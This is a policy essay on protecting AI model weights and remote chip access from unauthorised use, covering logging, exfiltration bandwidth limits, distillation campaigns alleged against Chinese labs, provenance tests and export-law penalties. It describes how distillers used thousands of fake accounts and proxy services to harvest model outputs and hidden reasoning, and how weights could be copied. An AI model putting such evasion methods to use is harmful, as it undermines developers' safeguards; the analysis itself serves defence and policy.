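Access logs are the natural place to start because they can show which login opened a file and when. But the contractor who maintains the server may be able to edit its logs. The bank can prevent this by sending every entry immediately to a second system that the contractor can't sign in to. If the developer runs that system, the bank can't edit the entries either, though it may not want an outside company to know who logs in to its servers.

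The contractor has no access to the internet carrier's records. Those records may show that the server sent a terabyte to an unfamiliar address one night, which would be a good reason to ask questions, though the transfer might have been a backup.

Attestation reports are hard to forge, but they cover only the moments when the bank's machine received the key. An auditor can notice things that no software records, such as a missing disk or a door that doesn't lock.

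A whistleblower at the start-up could provide evidence that the bank's records wouldn't contain. If she produced the model file, the developer could compare its hash with that of the original. Fine-tuning would change the hash, but the developer could still compare the two models' weights directly. A close match would be very strong evidence of copying, though it wouldn't show who copied the weights or whether the file came from the bank.

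### Work that the provider cannot see

A tenant that rents 800 H100s and uses confidential computing is harder for the operator in Johor to monitor. The operator knows how many chips the tenant has, how much electricity they use and how much data goes in and out, but it can't read the program or the data. If BIS asks whether the tenant is training a model for a Chinese company, the operator can't honestly say yes or no.

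Encryption that stops the operator from reading a tenant's business secrets also stops it from recognising a forbidden use. The tenant could share its attestation reports, which would help if it ran one fixed program, such as an approved program for serving a particular model. The operator would learn much less from a report on general training software, because the same program can train a fraud detector for a Malaysian bank or a chatbot for a client in Shenzhen.

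Hosted access involves the same conflict. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that a provider of advanced biological capabilities must retain some data to identify misuse. The report also shows that a provider can read the requests sent to its model. Anthropic says Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, including one that contained surveillance data from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

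The bank and the developer could agree on automated checks inside the protected environment that report only suspected misuse. The bank would have to accept that a false alarm might reveal a customer's letter, and the developer that it can't investigate anything the checks miss.

### How long a terabyte takes

A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 11.6 days at 1 megabyte per second.

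The text a model produces is much smaller than its weights. If the bank's model drafts 5,000 letters a day at 2 kilobytes each, it sends 10 megabytes a day and would need about 274 years to send a terabyte. The bank could limit traffic to ten times the normal amount to allow for busy days, and copying a terabyte of weights over that connection would still take about 27 years.

A busy commercial service needs a higher limit on outgoing data. A server that produces 10,000 pieces of text per second, at about four bytes each, sends 40 kilobytes per second and would take 289 days to send a terabyte. A hundred such servers would take under three days, so the developer has to consider the total that a site may send as well as the limit on each server.

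Slowing down a copy helps only if someone notices the copying. A limit of 1 megabyte per second gives staff 11.6 days to spot unusual traffic, which is long enough if they check daily but not if they check monthly. Such limits also do little to protect small models. A model with 7 billion weights at one byte each could be copied over the 40-kilobyte-per-second connection in about two days.

The limit doesn't stop a person from carrying a disk out of the building, and an administrator who sets it can also raise it. Cloud companies also have to move whole models when they open a new region or make a backup. On a connection that carries such transfers, volume alone won't distinguish an unauthorised copy from an authorised one, so the developer has to restrict who can start a transfer and where it can go.

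Even a perfect limit lets the model's answers out, since customers pay for them. Sixteen million answers of 2 kilobytes each come to 32 gigabytes. That is about 3 per cent of the size of the trillion-weight file, and it is enough to train another model on.

### Training on the answers

In distillation, a "teacher" model answers a large set of questions, and a developer trains a "student" model on the results. For each piece of text in the teacher's answer, the training software looks at the probability that the student gave to that piece and adjusts the student's weights to raise it. If the question is x and the pieces of the answer are y₁, y₂ and so on, the software tries to minimise

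L = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − …

where p is the student's probability for each piece, given the question and the pieces before it. A piece that the student considered only 10 per cent likely adds about 2.3 to L. If training raises that to 80 per cent, the piece adds about 0.2.

A developer that distils its own model can use the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token as well as the finished text. Hosted customers usually get only the answers, so they probably need more of them. A teacher can also grade the student's attempts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude for grading as well as for answers.

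The student model learns to imitate the teacher on the questions in the training set and on similar ones. Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation from a leading model could also help a student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks, even when the teacher's answers contained little about those subjects.

The student has its own weights, not a copy of the teacher's. It may have far fewer, and it may do badly on subjects that nobody asked the teacher about. Its developer still needs chips and a reasonably capable model to start from. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned about distillation in April but said only that the resulting models "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost.

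Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to the student. This must be true of the separate software that screens requests to Claude, because the student doesn't come with it. A student could learn to refuse dangerous requests by training on examples of refusals, but only if its developer included them in the training data.

As Liu (2026) points out in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, distillation is also an ordinary technique that leading laboratories often use to make cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission, which Anthropic's terms forbid. A promise not to access the weights doesn't cover this, and neither do current export controls, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*.

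### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models (Taipei Times, 2026). In passages quoted by The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from. Neither report gives the number of accounts or requests.

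Anthropic published numbers later that month. In June, it accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* describes. Its September report covered seven Chinese companies, including SenseTime and MiniMax, for which it gave no new totals. On 30 September, OpenAI issued a statement about a July campaign. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* gives the figures.

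| Accuser and date | Accused | Accounts | Exchanges or requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | About 24,000 in total | Over 150,000, 3.4 million and 13 million respectively |
| Anthropic, June | Alibaba | About 25,000 | 28.8 million, April to June |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 3,500 at the peak | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | 5,380 in one ten-day period | Over 23 million, May to July |
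| Anthropic, September | DeepSeek | No figure | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Anthropic, September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 in one ten-day period | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Anthropic, September | Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days |
| OpenAI, September | People associated with Moonshot, for a "core cluster" only | Over 4,000 in two days; over 15,000 in a related group | 16,000 in those two days |

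Many of these accounts would have looked harmless on their own. In the ten-day period, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts sent nearly 300,000 requests, an average of fewer than six a day per account. The 16,000 requests in OpenAI's case averaged about four per user. Limiting the number of requests per account would not have stopped either campaign, so the companies had to find accounts that behaved alike.

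Anthropic says it identified who was sending the requests by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other data attached to them. It matched some of this data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people using their platforms.

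All this would be good evidence if outsiders could examine it, but the February post contains no log entries, and its one sample prompt only "approximates" the real ones. OpenAI published even less to support its attribution. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming people linked to Moonshot. A company has legitimate reasons to keep such records private, since they contain customers' data and could help the next distiller avoid detection, but readers then have to rely on a company that competes with the accused.

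Anthropic's two figures for Alibaba differ by a factor of about five. They cover different periods, and the larger figure is possible at the reported peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic may also have traced more accounts to Alibaba after June. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which must have made it harder to tell whose requests were whose.

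A provider's logs normally show what a customer asked but not how the customer used the answers. Anthropic may have seen more, because it says SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If so, the requests themselves would reveal the purpose. The evidence against OpenAI's July users seems weaker on this point. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says only that their activity was "consistent with" distillation. The requests sought the model's hidden working notes, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI did not say how often they succeeded.

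American security agencies have backed the general accusation. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory. According to CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They may have intelligence that the AI companies lack. But Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had strongly supported the investigation, so the advisory probably isn't fully independent confirmation.

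### Replies and independent doubts

Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. One of its employees, Randy Xian, joked on X that the company must have set a world record, because K3 came out only 15 days after Anthropic's Fable 5 "went public" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). That isn't quite accurate, because Fable 5 had also been available for three days in June. Still, the timing is a fair objection to the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable 5, though not to the charge that it had been collecting answers from older Claude models for months.

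According to Caixin Global, the advisory accuses Moonshot of using "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't support this very well. It describes campaigns against Anthropic's Opus models and mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. Zhipu made the attempt on Fable that the report describes, and gave up. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

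DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to questions about the September report and Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". Alibaba had not replied to the state-run Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Tian Feng, the expert they quoted, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

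Some critics had no obvious stake in a Chinese laboratory. Shen reports that several AI experts called the government's July claims about K3 "political" or "reckless", and argued that a model's output isn't protected by copyright. Calling the claims political or reckless was reasonable at the time, because officials had published no evidence. The copyright argument is about whether distillation is theft, not whether it happened. A July letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others defended distillation as an essential technique, and asked policymakers not to confuse it with unauthorised data collection, also has no bearing on whether it happened.

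Judging by the published evidence, people at several Chinese laboratories probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Two American companies and three agencies describe similar conduct, and some of Anthropic's details are specific enough that an accused company could rebut them if they were false. It is far less certain how much the answers improved any particular Chinese model.

The evidence was weaker still for October reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that the reports rested largely on anonymous sources, with no published logs or training data. It adds that similar outputs don't prove that one company trained on another's answers.

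### Testing a suspect model

The developer can also query the start-up's model directly. Researchers have designed several tests of whether one model derives from another, and most of them need only the suspected model's ordinary outputs.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) samples a suspect model's answers and estimates how close their probabilities are to those of a possible parent model. A fine-tuned model usually stays closer to its true parent than to unrelated models. The test reached 90 to 95 per cent precision (the share of reported relationships that were real) and 80 to 90 per cent recall (the share of real relationships that it found).

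Those results are good enough to justify an investigation, but not to prove a case. Suppose a similar test identifies 85 per cent of derived models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unrelated ones. If the developer tests 100 models and only one derives from its own, it can expect about five false alarms and may still miss the derived model.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents a test based on the order of a developer's training examples. Developers usually shuffle these at random, and a language model tends to memorize the later ones better. If a suspect model shows the same pattern on the developer's examples, it probably derives from the developer's model. An unrelated model could match only by chance, and the developer can calculate how likely that is. The developer doesn't need to plant a secret mark in the model beforehand, but an outside expert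 would need the developer's training records to repeat the test.

Two other tests rely on a fingerprint, a pattern of responses that a derived model should keep. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) takes the fingerprint from the original, to which the owner has full access, and looks for it in the suspect. It counts a model as derived if it was made by further training the original or by storing the original's weights at lower precision. *Stemma* (2026) needs the original's probabilities but only text from the suspect. It assumes that nobody has adapted the suspect to avoid the test, which may not be true if a company is knowingly using stolen weights.

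If the start-up's model tested positive, the developer would have good reason to suspect copied weights. A negative result would not rule out distillation, because these tests are mainly designed to detect models made from the original's weights. If the start-up trained its own model on millions of the original's answers, the result could still appear unrelated to the original. The developer also couldn't test the model if the start-up kept it for private use.

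To prove distillation, the developer would ideally compare its logs with the start-up's training data. If thousands of the logged answers appeared there word for word, it would be hard to believe this was a coincidence. But the developer is unlikely to see that data unless an employee leaks it or a court orders the start-up to hand it over.

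## Penalties and remedies for a broken commitment

Suppose a former employee of a data centre operator in Johor contacts the company that supplied its servers. The operator bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 and promised the supplier that no D:5 company would use them remotely. She says the operator has been renting 700 of them to a Chinese company's subsidiary for the past year. That is below the 758 chips at which BIS requires a licence and less than half of the data centre, so the rental may well be lawful, and the supplier has to rely on its contract.

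### Remedies under the contract

The supplier's quickest option is to suspend deliveries, repairs and technical support, which many contracts allow on reasonable suspicion of a breach. Termination usually takes longer, because the operator often has a set period, perhaps 30 days, to fix the breach. If it ends the rental on the 29th day, it may keep both its supply contract and a year's rent. The chips also keep running during that period, because the operator owns them.

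The supplier can also ask a court or arbitrator for an injunction ordering an end to the rental. This remedy suits the breach fairly well because the rental is ongoing and an inspector could check whether it has stopped.

Damages are a poor remedy when an operator breaks its commitment by renting out access that the contract forbids. They normally compensate a company for its losses, and the chip supplier has lost nothing, since the operator paid for its chips and may soon want more. Any harm from the rental would be to American national security, and the supplier can't claim for that. The contract should therefore fix in advance a sum that the operator must pay for a breach, say $5 million. English and American courts can refuse to enforce such a sum if it is out of proportion to the interest it protects, so the supplier should be ready to explain the amount. Microsoft's agreement with G42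 reportedly provides for financial penalties.

A developer whose weights have been copied would struggle to put a figure on its loss. It would first have to show that the copy came from the bank in Kuala Lumpur and not from one of its other sites. Because it still has the model, it would also have to show which customers it lost to the start-up in Shenzhen, and that they wouldn't have switched to another cheap model anyway. The hundreds of millions of dollars it spent on development are closer to what the start-up saved than to what the developer lost. Trade-secret law sometimes lets the owner claim the other side's gain, but contracts often cap liability. If the cap were one year's fees, a bank that pays $400,000 a year would owe at most that amount for losing control of the model.

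Around 2008, engineers left Motorola Solutions' Malaysian office for Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, and took thousands of confidential documents with them. Motorola sued in Chicago in 2017, and in 2020 a jury awarded it about $765 million, which the courts later reduced. The case took years even though it was easier than most would be against a foreign start-up. Hytera sold its radios in the United States, so Motorola could point to actual sales and Hytera had a business there to protect. A start-up with no American customers might ignore such a suit.

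The same problem arises with the operator in Johor if it has no assets in the United States. Malaysia has a simple procedure for registering judgments from certain countries, but the United States isn't one of them. The supplier would have to file a new lawsuit in Malaysia based on its American judgment, which generally works only if the judgment is for money, not if it orders the operator to stop doing something. An arbitration award is easier to enforce abroad. More than 170 countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and China, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce foreign awards with limited exceptions. One exception is public policy, and a Chinese court might well apply it to an award that punishes a company for serving Chinese customers. An award is also of little use if the company that signed the contract has no assets.

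A court can't reliably get copied weights back. It can order the start-up to delete the file and swear that it has done so, but nobody can search every disk the start-up might own, and the order doesn't bind a stranger who has already bought a copy. An injunction could still make the copy less valuable by keeping the start-up from selling its model in countries whose courts enforce the order.

### When breaking a promise also breaks export law

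A broken promise matters to BIS if the conduct needed a licence, broke the conditions of one, or involved a false statement.

| What happens | Is it an export violation? |
|---|---|
| The operator rents 700 of its 2,000 H100s to a Chinese subsidiary | Probably not |
| It increases the rental to 800 without a licence | Yes, because the change of use counts as an in-country transfer |
| It tells the supplier that it has no Chinese tenants, and the supplier repeats this in a licence application | Probably, as a false statement, even if it rents out only 700 |
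| A Chinese cloud company buys H200s under the January 2026 policy and lets a military laboratory log in | Yes, if the licence forbids it |
| A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore uses Claude against Anthropic's terms | Probably not |
| A bank employee copies a closed model's weights to a laptop in Kuala Lumpur | Probably not, though it may be a crime under other laws |

The EAR prohibit false statements to BIS, whether made directly or through another person. The operator could therefore break American law without ever writing to an American official. The EAR also treat a statement as continuing, so anyone who made one has to tell BIS when an important fact changes. If the operator truthfully reported no Chinese tenants in January and accepted one in June, it would have to report the change.

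The outcome is less clear if the supplier only files the operator's answer with its records of the data centre's customer checks. A lie in those records could count as a false statement made in connection with an export, but that connection would be harder to show if the lie concerned a lawful rental two years after delivery.

BIS can remove some of this doubt by making the promise a licence condition. The January 2026 policy on chip sales to China (Federal Register, 2026) requires the buyer to run rigorous customer checks "to screen and prevent unauthorized remote access". If the buyer neglects them, the government can act even if Nvidia does not want to.

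Export law mostly does not cover the use of hosted models. Copied weights are probably EAR99, the category of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) for items that usually need no export license. Copying them is the breach that hurts a developer most, but it could be lawful under the EAR unless the weights go to a company on the Entity List. Renting out 758 chips, by contrast, is not lawful under the EAR.

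### Fines and export bans

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, each criminal violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil maximum is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The $374,474 figure dates from January 2025, and the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still listed it in August 2026.

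For a large rental, the value of the transaction matters much more than the fixed amount. At $2.50 an hour, 800 H100s bring in about $17.5 million a year, which would allow a fine of about $35 million. But the chips never move in a rental, and BIS hasn't explained whether it would value the transaction by the rent, the price of the chips or something else.

BIS can also revoke a company's licences and bar it from exporting, as it explained in the Federal Register (2024). After some criminal convictions, this ban can last ten years and extend to related persons, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4819*. The convicted person also forfeits property used in the crime or gained from it.

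It isn't clear whether BIS has penalised anyone specifically for remote access. Its best-known cases of 2026 concerned goods. In February, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over equipment that reached China through South Korea. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) calls this the second-highest penalty BIS has imposed. The penalty was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. According to LexBlog, BIS usually settles for less, often much less. The company also had to accept audits and a suspended export ban.

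BIS fined Exyte, a German engineering company, $1.5 million over transactions worth about $2.8 million. Distributors working for one of its Chinese subsidiaries had supplied goods to a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke points out that BIS imposed the fine even though the goods were only EAR99, the distributors were remote from Exyte, and Exyte had reported the violation itself. A company that lets resellers deal with its customers could face a similar penalty.

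There may be few remote-access cases because most of the industry believed until November 2026 that such rentals were legal. The first cases could follow the February 2027 deadline for existing data centres, and fines may be higher by then. The *ECRA Penalty Increase Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would raise the civil maximum to four times the transaction's value and the statute's base amount from $300,000 to $1.2 million. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are already rising while government training for exporters has slowed.

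### Reporting a violation

A company that discovers its own violation can disclose it before BIS finds out. Mondaq says that timely disclosure can still earn meaningful credit, even in cases about semiconductors and China. Exyte's fine was a little over half the value of its transactions, while Applied Materials' fine was twice the value of its transactions. The facts of the two cases differed, so disclosure doesn't explain the whole gap.

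In March 2026, the Justice Department announced that companies should report certain violations of national security laws directly to its National Security Division, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *National Security Division Stakes Claim as the Front Door*. A company that reports a possible crime only to the Bureau of Industry and Security might therefore miss out on leniency from prosecutors.

In a February notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that disclosures and information from people with direct knowledge strengthen its enforcement. The former employee in Johor could go to BIS herself. If the operator had rented out 800 chips, her report might start a case that neither the operator nor its supplier wanted.

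### Losing future chips

BIS may have trouble collecting a fine from a Malaysian company with no American assets, but it can stop that company from getting more American chips. In its November rule, BIS warned that it would consider Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign persons involved in evasion. It also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips.

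BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List even if the company has broken no American law, as Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) explains. BIS only has to find that the company acts against American security or foreign policy interests. So the operator with 700 chips could still be listed, although it stayed below the threshold.

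The EAR can also restrict the use of chips that are already installed. They forbid people to service, finance or use an item if they know that someone exported it illegally. BIS applied this prohibition to Huawei's AI chips in 2025. It could also apply to H100s that a supplier shipped without a required licence, and a repair firm that knew about the violation could not legally service them.

These threats matter much less to a company that someone set up for a single deal and plans to close afterwards.

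### When the enforcer profits from the customer

The operator, its supplier and the reseller of hosted models each have some reason not to look too closely at customers, especially if their competitors don't. The operator knows its tenants best but would lose their rent by reporting them. The supplier knows them next best, but their rent may help pay for the operator's next order. The reseller earns money from every customer it doesn't question.

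Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, shows that it can be hard to tell whether a seller has cut off a customer. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of helping to move Nvidia chips to China, which would be diversion of the chips themselves, not remote access. Megaspeed says it complies with all laws. The Commerce and Justice Departments said in a joint statement that Commerce requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the following month (Khaleej Times, *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

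But a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months, according to a New York Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. The article says the chips may have come from Nvidia or through third parties. Nvidia has argued that the Commerce Department allowed it to ship to Megaspeed. If so, the list had an exception that wasn't public.

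Public enforcement can have conflicts of interest too, because the Commerce Department both promotes American exports and polices them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in*, relays another New York Times report about the case. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), most of that account comes from unnamed officials, and the Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". The two departments say Justice took the lead after agents visited Megaspeed in June 2025. As of 1 December 2026, no charges or court filings were public, so it is too early to conclude that Nvidia's lawyer stopped the investigation.

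### An illustration of when a breach pays

The figures in this illustration are invented, apart from the legal maximum and the comparison with Exyte's fine. Suppose local tenants pay the operator in Johor $2 an hour for each H100 and the Chinese subsidiary pays $2.50. Over a year, the extra 50 cents on 700 chips comes to about $3.1 million. If G is this gain, p the chance that someone detects the breach, and L the operator's total loss if they do, the breach pays when

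G > p × L

Suppose p is 10 per cent and L is $20 million. L is the sum of agreed damages and the profit the operator loses when its supplier stops selling to it. The expected loss is then $2 million, and the breach is profitable. The table shows how several changes affect this result. Its figures for the licence condition are based on BIS calculating the fine from a year's rent of $15.3 million and collecting it.

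| Arrangement | p | L | p × L | Does the breach pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise only | 10% | $20m | $2.0m | Yes, by $1.1m |
| Surprise audits | 25% | $20m | $5.0m | No |
| Additional deposit of $10m | 10% | $30m | $3.0m | Yes, barely |
| Licence condition, fine in proportion to Exyte's | 10% | $28.2m | $2.8m | Yes, by $0.2m |
| Licence condition, maximum fine | 10% | $50.7m | $5.1m | No |
| Audits and deposit | 25% | $30m | $7.5m | No |

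On these figures, moderately good audits deter the operator more than a large deposit does. The audits would only have to raise the chance of detection to a little over 15 per cent. The licence condition deters the operator if it expects the maximum fine, but not if it expects to be treated as Exyte was. The condition would deter more if the operator also feared losing access to future chips.

A deposit is more useful against a company with few assets. An operator worth only $5 million can't lose $20 million, however large the award, so its expected loss is $500,000 and a breach looks very attractive. A deposit of $30 million from its parent company, held by a bank until the contract ends, would raise the expected loss to $3.5 million. Someone other than the supplier should decide when the deposit is forfeited, because the supplier may not want to offend a good customer.

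The calculation also leaves out the threat of prison, which may deter managers more than a fine deters their company, and breaches that result from carelessness rather than a decision about profit.

Financial penalties are a poor deterrent against copying model weights. If a stolen model saves its new owner $300 million and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed $3 billion to deter the theft. No ordinary bank would put up a deposit that large to use a model for writing letters. The bank may not even gain from the theft, since a contractor could sell the file for a few million dollars and leave the bank to face the claim. A developer would do better to spend its money on making the file hard to copy.

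### Cutting off the service

With hosted access, the developer can suspend a customer's account without first winning a case, and the customer loses access to the model within minutes. If the customer turns out to be innocent, the developer can restore access the same day.

Suspending a customer's account doesn't recover what the customer has already taken. A company that has collected 16 million answers from a model can still train on them after it loses its account. A tenant that rents chips can leave with the weights it trained, and someone who has copied the developer's own weights keeps the copy.

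A shutdown can also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong, as the one in June 2026 did. President Macron warned that month about a United States that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". His concern was reasonable. The National Law Review points to an earlier letter that, in April 2025, stopped Nvidia's sales of its H20 chips to China and led the company to take a $5.5 billion charge. Sales resumed that July without any public document.

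The US government responded to the disruption by restoring access for some customers before others. When the National Law Review article appeared in July, Fable 5 was available again, but Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. This may have satisfied those institutions, but it gave other customers little reason to feel secure.

A better answer to Macron is that the control that lets providers stop a service also lets them stop criminals and repair a faulty model. A developer that couldn't cut off a customer in breach would probably offer its best models to fewer foreign companies. Developers could also promise to suspend only the account at fault, give reasons, and allow an appeal, but they can't promise to keep serving a customer after their own government has forbidden it.

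Other governments are paying for alternatives, including the European Union's AI "gigafactories" and national programmes in India, Japan and South Korea. A National Law Review article doubts that these will bring independence, since the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for the most advanced AI. Many national models also build on foreign ones, as the Emirati model K2 Think does on a base from Alibaba. The article says such projects merely repackage the dependence. That seems too harsh about downloaded weights, which keep working whatever the US or Chinese government decides, but it is fair about new chips and better versions of the model.

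The bank already runs gpt-oss-120b in Johor to detect fraud. A cheaper safeguard would be to keep a second copy ready to draft letters. The drafts might be worse, but customers would still get replies.

### Making the promise stronger

A government could sign the contract alongside the two companies. In the first example, the supplier had no loss to claim and little wish to annoy its customer, but the US government would have an interest of its own and could claim the agreed sum directly. A licence condition does much the same for chips and adds public penalties, so a government signature would be most useful for things that need no licence, such as hosted access and probably most weights. The bank would want something in return, perhaps 90 days' notice before any shutdown. The government would surely insist on an exception for national security, which would cover the kind of shutdown the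 bank worries about.

Independent audits, which BIS recommended to chip suppliers in 2025, are less ambitious and easier to introduce. An auditor the operator chooses and pays has much the same conflict of interest as the supplier. The supplier or BIS could instead choose the auditor and bill the operator. Auditors would find a forbidden tenant more easily than a copied file, because a tenant leaves a record of contracts and monthly payments.

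Expiring keys take effect even if nobody notices a breach or wants to act on it, but they don't stop a thief who already has the readable weights. They also make an honest customer more dependent on the developer than any other remedy does, because a lost connection or a new government order can cut off the customer's access just as a breach would.

Duties on resellers would make the company that already holds the customers' contracts responsible for checking them. A reseller could have to verify who owns each customer and pay a fixed sum for each excluded company it knowingly serves. It would probably fear losing the right to resell more than paying that sum. Small resellers might stop reselling if the checks cost more than they earn, and a customer that lies well can fool even a careful reseller.

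The bank could offer to allow two surprise audits a year in exchange for a 30-day key to its encrypted copy, instead of a one-day key. The developer might accept if it could refuse to renew the key whenever auditors found an unexplained login. The bank would want the contract to allow other refusals only for unpaid bills or government orders.
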